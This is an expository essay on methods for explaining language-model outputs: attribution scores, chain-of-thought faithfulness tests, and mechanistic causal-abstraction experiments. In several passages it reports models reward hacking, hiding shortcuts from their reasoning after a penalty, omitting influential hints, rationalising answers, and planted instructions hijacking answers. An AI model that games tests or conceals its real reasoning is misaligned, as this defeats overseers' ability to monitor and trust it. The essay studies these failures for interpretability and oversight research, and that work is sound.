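When a summary contains a false fact, the first two contracts can lead to different repairs. If the model's own half-finished sentence made the false word likely, the developer might change how the model generates text. If a passage in the source document gets the credit under the second contract, the developer can check whether the model misread it. Neither result is conclusive, because the model may have misread the document three sentences earlier and then continued consistently from its mistake. If those earlier sentences are held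 fixed, the misread passage could get almost no credit.

Nguyen's test of Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small language model with published weights, shows how much these choices matter. The answers were at most 16 tokens long and were generated by always taking the most probable token. The model's own tokens received 29% of the credit, the question 25%, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) 10%, and the tokens that mark up the conversation 36%. Much of that 36% went to the marker at the start of the text, which has no content. Holding the model's own tokens fixed also changed how the prompt tokens ranked by credit. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order, and only a little over half of the top five tokens stayed in the top five.

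Even the choice between a token's raw score, its probability and the logarithm of its probability made a difference. The three rankings of the prompt tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with one another. The reason is that the gradient of the log-probability of token i contains a term for all the other tokens:

∇ log pᵢ = ∇uᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇uⱼ

where the u's are the raw scores. A prompt word that raises every token's raw score by the same amount raises uᵢ but leaves pᵢ unchanged. It gets credit under one choice and none under the other, so a report that gives only the method's name leaves out something important.

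### When the scores don't add up

Completeness can also fail in a language model such as OLMoE, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves the embeddings from zero to their real values, the router may switch experts, which makes the output jump, and the gradients don't include that jump. In the extreme case, the output jumps from 0 to 1 halfway along the path and is flat everywhere else. Every gradient is then zero, so the scores add up to 0 instead of 1.

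On 60 of the questions, Nguyen measured the missing amount as a share of the total change in output:

| Points on the path | Router chooses again at each point | Router keeps its original choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

These are medians. With 20 points and a free router, the error was 56%, so adding points didn't reliably help. Freezing the router's choice reduced the error on all 60 questions at 50 points and on 57 of them at 200. But the frozen model isn't quite the one the company runs, because it ignores that a different prompt might have used different experts. So the analyst again has to choose whether to measure the input's effect with the experts fixed or to include its effect on which experts are used.

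Nguyen used deletion and insertion tests to check whether scores that miss half the total are still useful. A deletion test removes tokens in order of their scores, highest first, and measures how quickly the score of the original output falls. An insertion test starts with the tokens hidden, restores them in the same order, and measures how quickly the output's score recovers. The rankings beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and for 78% under insertion. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with performance on the two tests (−0.26 and −0.22).

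These tests measure faithfulness to the model's outputs, not to its internal steps, and a random order is a weak baseline. They also use damaged text that may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Still, they show that a ranking shouldn't be discarded just because its scores don't add up as completeness requires. Nguyen correctly adds that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't strictly apply where completeness fails, but that doesn't make a method reliable.

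A deletion test must also match the contract. If only the prompt is eligible, the tester should delete only prompt tokens and measure the probability of the original answer. Letting the model write a new answer after each deletion would test something else.

### Tracing a statement back to its sources

Researchers have built several attribution methods especially for language models. Nguyen argues that these often answer different questions, although researchers compare them as competing methods. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding the sentences in a supplied document that led the model to make a particular statement. The paper distinguishes these from sentences that support the statement, which are what citations usually identify. A sentence that the model misread can cause a statement that nothing in the document supports.

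The method deletes random sets of sentences, about half of them each time, and records how probable the original statement is without them. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the statement, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence document about Antarctica. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat four other methods in tests on questions and news summaries with two language models.

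A sum can't represent every relationship between sentences. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the left-hand side of the formula is 4 if at least one of them is present and 0 if both are missing. Deleting either one alone leaves the value at 4, so neither seems to matter. Before its weights are pushed towards zero, ContextCite's formula gives each sentence a more sensible weight of 2, but it predicts 5 instead of 4 with both present and 1 instead of 0 with both missing. Anyone who relies on the scores should therefore also delete the top few sentences together and check the result.

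When ContextCite explains one statement within a longer answer, it holds the earlier part of the answer fixed, so it can miss a sentence in the prompt that influenced the statement through the model's own reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method designed to follow that influence. CAGE first uses any ordinary attribution method to score what came before each generated sentence. It replaces negative scores with zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. Then it passes the credit given to the model's own sentences back to the prompt.

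Suppose a prompt says "Mia buys three boxes of 12 eggs. She breaks two." The model writes "Three boxes hold 36 eggs" and then "She has 34 left." Imagine that the first generated sentence gets 0.9 of its credit from the boxes and 0.1 from the breakage. The answer gets 0.1 directly from the boxes, 0.3 from the breakage and 0.6 from the model's own first sentence. Counting only direct influence, the breakage matters three times as much as the boxes. With the indirect influence added, the result is different:

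boxes: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64
breakage: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying methods on four models. In deletion tests, CAGE did better than direct attribution in all 80 comparisons. The average improvement was 11% for the larger two models on two datasets, and 16% for all four models on mathematical problems. CAGE also spread credit more evenly over the sentences needed to solve the mathematical problems in 17 of 20 comparisons. This is weaker evidence, because it assumes that the model gave similar weight to every sentence a person would need. CAGE replaces negative scores with zero, so it discards evidence against an answer. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct account of what the network computes.

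*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) scores input tokens by their contribution to the prediction of a single next token, using a method designed to handle the flat stretches where gradients vanish. The method measures how sharply the output curves as a token's embedding changes, and adds how much the next-token probabilities shift when the token is masked. It then multiplies the sum by an estimate, based on the model's attention weights, of how much information flows from that token to the prediction. The masking part covers the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so an input token can score highly by moving probability between two alternatives that the model didn't choose, without making the chosen token more likely.

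Pramanik and colleagues report large leads for HETA over nine other methods, but one of their main results is inconsistent with the measure they define. They joined a passage from a story to a passage containing the answer to a science question, and measured the share of credit on the answer passage minus the share on the story. Since the shares add up to 1, the result must lie between −1 and 1, but the reported values for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10. HETA also needs more time and memory than simpler methods, so there is little reason to use it instead of them until someone recomputes that test.

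### Pictures as outputs

A language model gives a probability for each token, which is a natural score for attribution. An image generator outputs perhaps a million pixel values, and someone has to choose how to reduce them to one number before any method can divide it among the parts of the input. *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* (Manduchi, Pandey et al., 2024) gives such high-dimensional outputs as one reason why older interpretability methods often suit generators badly.

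One solution is to measure how far the picture changes, as Dehghani (2025) does in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* for editors that alter a photograph according to a written instruction. The method removes words from the instruction, runs the editor on each version and measures how far each resulting picture is from the original result. It then fits a weighted sum, much as ContextCite does, counting versions close to the original instruction more heavily in the fit. For the editor Instruct-Pix2Pix and the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the versions that kept "snowing" produced snowy scenes and the others didn't.

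A distance measures how much a word changed the picture, but not what it changed. Two words could get the same score even if one adds snow and the other turns the sky orange. An analyst interested in the snow could instead use a classifier's estimate of the probability that the picture contains snow, or compare only the pixels of the ground. If the random starting noise differs between runs, part of the distance comes from the noise, so the analyst should reuse the same noise or average over many runs.

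With a diffusion model, an analyst can also ask when a feature of the picture appeared. Nguyen describes this for text diffusion models, which begin with every word masked and fill in the positions over several stages. To find the stage that determined the answer "Paris" for the capital of France, an analyst can disturb one stage at a time and measure the change in the answer's probability. The same approach would work for a sixth finger on a generated hand. Scores for the words of the prompt would probably help little there, since the prompt is unlikely to have mentioned fingers.

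### What attribution can still deliver

Attribution is most useful for narrowing down what to check. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in documents to hijack a model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential part more than 95% of the time, which leaves a person much less to read. They also asked Llama-3-8B, a small language model, whether its own answers were correct, giving it only the top-ranked sentences for each one. It identified its mistakes substantially better than when it had the whole document.

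In both cases, something other than the scores confirmed the finding, as it did in two cases from Sundararajan and colleagues. In a network that classified questions, the name "charles" got credit for the prediction that a question needed a yes-or-no answer. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours got identical scores. This pointed to a fault, and an inspection of the network's design confirmed that it wasn't combining information about neighbouring atoms properly.

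For the rejected job candidate, a usable result might be that deleting the sentence about a senior job lowers the probability of "no" from 0.9 to 0.4 when the model's reasoning up to that point is held fixed. Anyone with access to the probabilities can check this by repeating the deletion. The result doesn't show what would happen if the candidate reworded the sentence, or whether the model would have reasoned differently without it. To find that out, someone has to change the résumé and generate the whole answer again many times.

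## Using the model's own account of why it answered

A rejected candidate might prefer to skip the scores and ask the model why it said no. The model may have written out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought, and it can also write an explanation afterwards if asked. Both are self-explanations, meaning a model's own statements of why it produced an output. They are easy to produce, anyone can read them, and they usually sound convincing.

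The network processes the reasoning when it produces the "no", so the reasoning can be one of the causes. An explanation given afterwards cannot be. The model generates it like any other text, from a prompt that now contains the résumé, the reasoning and the "no". Language models do reuse activations from earlier tokens when they generate later ones, so the explanation could draw on traces of the original computation, though only experiments can show whether it does. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) therefore concludes too quickly that models have no access to the process behind their answers and that these explanations are unlikely to be real introspection.

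A self-explanation might count as the explanation because it caused the answer, because it truly reports the causes, or because it helps people predict what the model will do. It can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a model leans towards rejecting a candidate because of their name, then writes that the candidate is overqualified, and this remark makes rejection almost certain. The remark is a cause of the rejection, but it is a poor report because it leaves out the name, the cause the candidate most needs to know about. It could still help people predict the model's decisions if the model treats most people with senior jobs the same way.

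### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

A researcher can test whether a model's reasoning is a cause of its answer by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then letting the model finish. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two such studies in which models often reached the same conclusion even after the researchers broke the logic.

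An unchanged answer shows that the model can reach the same answer without that piece of text. The text may still have played a part in the original run, since the model may have corrected the planted mistake or had another way to get there. A changed answer is more informative. In the hiring experiments of Macar and colleagues, remarks that an earlier job was "more senior" changed the share of rejections, so the reasoning there affected the outcome.

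Asking a model for reasons can change its decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which asking for an explanation changed how accurately models answered. If a company adds "explain your decision" to its screening prompt, it may get explanations from a system that rejects different people than the original did. The company can check by comparing rejection rates with and without the request.

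### The planted-hint test

An accurate account has to mention what influenced the answer, and researchers rarely know what did. The planted-hint test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets around this by adding a known influence. They gave models misleading cues, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, and found that the cues influenced the models' answers without appearing in their stated reasoning.

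Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researcher asks again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model switches to C. Only the hint has changed, so it presumably caused the switch. The researcher counts the new reasoning as faithful if the model acknowledges the professor's influence in it, and as unfaithful if the model argues for C on the merits without mentioning the professor. The score is the share of switches in which the model acknowledged the hint.

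Young applied the test to 12 reasoning models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2025) found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than the model's size did.

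A single score for a model can hide large differences between types of hint. When the hint appealed to the model's tendency to agree with users, the average reporting rate was 53.9%. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Scores also depend on the method of classification. When Young compared three methods on the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for the user-pleasing hints two of the classifiers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

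Which text the user sees also matters. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress it. But final answers may omit the hint only because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually find no mention of the hint.

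The test assumes that the content of the hint caused the switch. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even removing a comma can change a model's output, and that a single run is weak evidence. Young ran each version once, at a temperature of zero, so some of the switches may have come from the change in wording alone. In those cases, the hint's content had no influence for the model to report. Adding a version with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint, and running every version several times, would show how often this happens.

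Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test becomes less informative as models improve, because it can only score a model on hints that mislead it, and better models are misled by fewer. The test also covers only the cues that someone thought of planting. *Would this change your answer?* found cases in which the reasoning gave no false cause but left out an important part of the decision. A reader who checked this reasoning for false statements would find none, and still couldn't predict what the model would do.

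### Unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions

A model's stated reasoning can fail to fit its answers even when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions that compared the same two things in opposite orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India was south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no", correctly reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered "no" again.

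Either argument might be acceptable on its own, but no single rule about "south of" leads to both answers. The model correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs of the first question and incorrectly answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs of the second.

The full test had 4,834 pairs, with ten runs of each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
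- Across similar questions, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question with the lower accuracy was one where this lean pointed to the wrong answer.

By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a low limit on reasoning length, on only two pairs (0.04%). Claude was unfaithful slightly more often with a higher limit. It invented reasons for a "yes" or a "no" on some questions that it had declined to answer under the lower limit for lack of information. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

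Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the lean comes first and the model then writes reasoning to fit it, but they accept that they haven't settled this. Swapping the order of a question might instead change which facts the model recalls, and the reasoning would then accurately explain a badly informed answer. Their best evidence against this second explanation is that the lean was partly detectable in the activations before the reasoning began. But information can be present in a network without affecting the output, so the next step would be to change those activations and see whether the answers change.

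They found a different failure on hard mathematical problems. Models sometimes jumped to the correct answer with a plainly illogical step and presented the result as if they had proved it. When the researchers showed the same model that step in a separate run, it classified the step as illogical.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can make a model's reasoning a less accurate account of why it answered. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and does nothing else. Models often discuss such shortcuts openly in their reasoning, and penalising them for this can teach them to use the shortcuts without mentioning them.

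*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that the run was small and not part of any production model, and that features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.

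The 61% refers to how often the model used words to do with hacking, so it can't be read as a fall in the number of shortcuts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% rise, 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, while the number it didn't mention quadrupled. Someone who tracked only the model's words would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

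In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. Google cites this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Even without such a penalty, a model's reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models on results alone, the models learned to exploit hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Anyone who relies on a model's reasoning as evidence should therefore find out how the developer trained it, particularly whether any reward or penalty depended on the reasoning.

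### Whether self-explanations help people predict the model

An incomplete explanation may still be a good guide to how the model will behave. Mayne and colleagues measured this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, then guessed the first model's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. This tests counterfactual simulatability, which is how far an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs.

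The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A gain of 100% was impossible because the models answered inconsistently. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the explanations.

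Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models were drawing on knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which counts against the view that models have no access at all to how they reach their answers. The small margin also shows that this access contributes little. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the borrowed ones, so a different model that had seen only the question and the answer could provide nearly nine-tenths of the benefit.

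Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Gains were lowest on such dilemmas, at 6% on average, and highest on diabetes, at 43%. When the task was to predict people's incomes, changes to education and occupation raised the risk of a misleading explanation, while changes to race and sex made no difference. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble putting their criteria into words and weren't covering up bias.

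All the predictors in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people, who guessed GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. Over 700 questions that is about 15 more correct guesses, which may well be chance. The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for humans as well as for models, but the human results don't support this. Accuracy fell slightly for one of the seven kinds of follow-up question and didn't change for another.

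According to the participants' notes, an explanation helped when it contained a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. Another explanation, in which the model compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, misled a participant. The participant took the comparison as a sign of how the model would judge police officers, and changed a correct guess to a wrong one.

Hong and Roth also had language models guess, and the models improved far more than the people did, by about 15 points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one. But the models' guesses matched the people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Good results with model predictors, including those of Mayne and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a job candidate. For these models, explanations written after the answer were as useful as reasoning written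 before it, and on average very slightly more so, even though only the earlier reasoning could have helped cause the answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to assess. If a model rejects a job candidate and cites the seniority of the candidate's last job, a recruiter can check that claim against the résumé, whether or not it influenced the model's decision. This may lead to a better decision about the candidate, but it doesn't explain why the model rejected them.

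### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

A model can also explain an answer by editing the input so that its own answer changes. Anyone can check this explanation by running the model on the edited text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) tested ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with about one billion to over 70 billion weights. Each model classified a text, for example labelling a film review positive or negative. It then made the smallest edit that it expected to reverse the classification, and classified the edited text. The edit counted as faithful if the classification changed.

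Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern among the small Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among the proprietary ones, so size may stop helping once a model is reasonably capable.

In one version of the prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues told the model to name the key evidence for its classification before making its edits. The edits became smaller and fell more often on the phrases that human annotators had marked as important, but they reversed the model's classification less often. The prompt had made the explanations look more like the ones people would give while making them less accurate about the model, so a reader who judged them by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less accurate ones.

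A successful edit shows only that the change was enough to reverse the model's answer. A model could make a negative review positive by adding "I loved it anyway" without changing whatever made it negative. Larger models may also succeed because they write better edits in general, not because they know themselves better. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could have another model write the edits, as Mayne and colleagues did.

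### When the answer and the reasoning form together

So far the reasoning has come either before or after the answer. In DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, the reasoning and the answer can develop at the same time. The model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block over up to 48 steps, though 12 to 16 are usually enough. Between steps it passes on the current tokens, which a person can read, and a list of numbers for each position, which a person can't. Each list is an average of the possible tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities.

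In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated how much it matters whether the blends are readable by finding the longest chain of computation between two readable points. If the blends are unreadable, this chain is up to 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4, the ordinary language model that DiffusionGemma adapts, compared with only 1.1 times as long if they are readable.

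Engels and colleagues reduced each blend of tokens passed between the steps to those with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it didn't need the discarded tokens for those tasks. Even in the first steps, over 85% of the remaining tokens were recognisable guesses at the final text. The researchers defined a guess generously, including tokens that ended up as many as ten places away and any of the 50 tokens most similar to a final one. Still, most of what passes between the steps seems to be draft text.

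Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning second. An ordinary language model that obeys has to write a number before any reasoning, and can't go back and change it. DiffusionGemma's drafts show 9 as the leading answer at the fourth step. The model then filled in the reasoning below it and changed the answer to 8 within three more steps. (The squares of 21 to 28 fit; 9 would be right if 400 itself counted.) The reasoning may well have been one of the causes of the final answer, even though it comes after the answer in the text. The order of events suggests this but doesn't prove it. A direct test would overwrite the reasoning partway through and check whether the 9 stays.

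The finished text can also leave out something the model used. In another case, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In successful attempts, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following terms, and then replaced it, so the 3 does not appear in the output.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell from the finished text what had influenced an answer, or which method the model had used to solve a problem. The monitor did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. They couldn't compare how well it caught misbehaviour, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one test for it. The texts in these tests ran over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma writes its blocks in order, much as an ordinary model writes tokens. For an answer that fits in a single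 block, an investigator should save the intermediate steps as well.

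## Explaining an output by the model's internal mechanism

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 correctly. When researchers asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and found a different method. One part of the network estimated the sum as near 92, another computed that the last digit was 5, and the two results together gave 95.

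Someone who saw only the answer couldn't tell these methods apart. A mechanistic explanation has to get the steps right as well as the answer. It consists of an algorithm and a mapping from each step to the part of the network that carries it out, called a circuit. Without the mapping, an experimenter wouldn't know where to intervene to test the algorithm.

### Swapping an intermediate result

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the standard test with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b, holds the result in a group of units, and then adds c. An experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activations of those units, which should represent 9. The experimenter then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrites the same units with the saved activations partway through,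 and lets the computation finish.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If it still outputs 6, the values in those units don't affect the answer. If it outputs 15, the units hold everything the answer depends on, including c. Replacing a signal with the one from another input is called patching, and removing a signal is called ablation. Patching is called an interchange intervention when an algorithm is used to predict the resulting output.

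An output of 12 isn't enough to confirm the hypothesis, because the units could hold b + c instead. The swap would then bring in 5 + 6 = 11, the network would add 1, and the output would again be 12. Taking the activations from a run on (4, 6, 9) separates the two hypotheses, because the output would be 10 + 3 = 13 if the units hold a + b, and 15 + 1 = 16 if they hold b + c. So the experimenter needs to test many varied pairs of inputs.

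If the network and the algorithm agree on every such swap, for every intermediate step, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that matching interventions on both have matching effects. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps on which the two agree, called interchange accuracy:

accuracy = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[N(x; L ← x′) = A(x; S ← x′)]

D is a set of pairs of inputs. N(x; L ← x′) is the network's output on x when the units L take their activations from a run on x′, and A(x; S ← x′) is the algorithm's output on x when step S takes its value from x′. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an accuracy of 100% means the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower accuracy means it approximately abstracts it. Strictly, this holds only for the pairs in D.

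The test gives stronger evidence than a probe, a small model that learns to read information from the activations. A probe can find information that the network never uses. The test also gives more detail than feature attribution, which could score the units but wouldn't show that they hold a + b or that the network then adds c.

Checking whether two outputs are equal is too crude a test for sampled text, because a swap can greatly change an answer's probability without changing which answer is most probable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) leaves probability out of its theory because the network, unlike the sampler, is deterministic. But an experimenter can treat the network's probabilities as the output, and the theory allows any measure of similarity instead of a test for equality.

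### When no single algorithm fits

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the test on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, after training it to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without mistakes. Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In the layers between, each partial sum fitted only some of the swaps. The sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can't use the third number while it processes the second.

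The hypothesis that the network holds the total got a perfect score at every layer, even the early ones. This result is trivial because swapping everything that determines the answer also swaps the answer, whether or not the network has added anything yet. An algorithm with no intermediate steps can't fail the test, so a high score means little unless the hypothesis includes a substantial claim about the intermediate steps.

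Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different algorithms apply to different inputs, and leave some inputs without any intermediate step. They report accuracy together with the share of inputs covered by algorithms that do have an intermediate step. Readers can then tell whether an explanation is accurate because it is right or because it leaves out the difficult cases.

### Interventions that activate a dormant pathway

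The units that hold an intermediate result may also take part in other computations. So Pîslar and colleagues swapped a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted combination of many units, instead of whole units. They used a program to search for the direction that best reproduces the algorithm's results when swapped. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) warned that such a search can find a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

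For example, a network with three internal units can copy its input x to its output, where the output is 2 × unit 2 + unit 3. Unit 1 equals x but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 is always 0, although changing it would change the output. Unit 3 equals x and supplies the whole output.

On an input of 1 the units are (1, 0, 1), and on an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose the experimenter thinks that the sum of units 1 and 2 carries x. Swapping the value from the run on 5 into the run on 1 along this direction raises the sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each of the two units. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the hypothesis predicts. The same happens with every other pair of inputs, so the interchange accuracy is 100%, even though neither unit 1 nor unit 2 contributes to the output in an ordinary run.

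Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the intervention changes the output through an otherwise dormant pathway. They check for it by removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers. In the example, this leaves only unit 2, which is 0 on both inputs, so the swap no longer changes the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that by this definition, even desirable explanations can count as illusions. When a network spreads information over many units, a good direction may include a part that later layers ignore. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in real language models came from how that team had trained and evaluated its search.

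The reply is a good reason not to reject a direction merely because part of it has no effect. But it doesn't make the three-unit case an acceptable answer to "Why did the network output 1?", because the direction lets an experimenter control the output without showing how the output normally arises. An explanation of a particular output should therefore also show that, in the ordinary run, the units vary with the input in a way that later layers use.

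### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It has to be model-level, meaning it covers the network's probabilities but not the sampling. It has to be ontic, meaning it refers only to real things. An explanation of why a pen fell off a desk fails this condition if it begins with a push from the aether. It also has to be causal-mechanistic, with no gaps between cause and effect. The law that metals expand when heated doesn't explain the mechanism until we add that their atoms vibrate more strongly and move apart. Finally, it has to be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could prove it wrong.

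They also distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies match the model's at each layer. For 36 + 59, the school method gives the same output as the model but uses different steps, so it is only behaviourally faithful.

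Matching the activations at each layer is a demanding standard when the algorithm has two steps and the network has dozens of layers. A complete record of the network's arithmetic would meet this standard, but it would not be a helpful explanation. The interchange test is a better guide because it covers only the algorithm's steps and checks what the network does with the result of each one.

### Whether a network contains its own explanation

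Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers have to extract. They base this on the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. If our best scientific theories were far from the truth, their accurate predictions would be a miracle, so the theories are probably roughly true and the things they describe probably exist. They argue that neural networks also predict well on new data, so their internal structures probably correspond to real features of the world.

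They then apply the argument to the researcher's account of the network. An account that correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of interventions could be badly wrong only by a remarkable coincidence.

This second use of the argument is reasonable, but the first shows less than they need. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well using a system of circles that doesn't exist. A network can also predict well by combining memorised answers with rules of thumb, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept. If a network's activations do correspond to things in the world, the network is a good model of the world, but its behaviour isn't explained until someone describes the mechanism that produces it.

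A weaker claim is enough to justify the search for mechanisms, namely that only some internal steps produce the output and interventions can help us identify them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that each network has only one such explanation, but this doesn't follow from its success, because rival accounts may pass the same tests.

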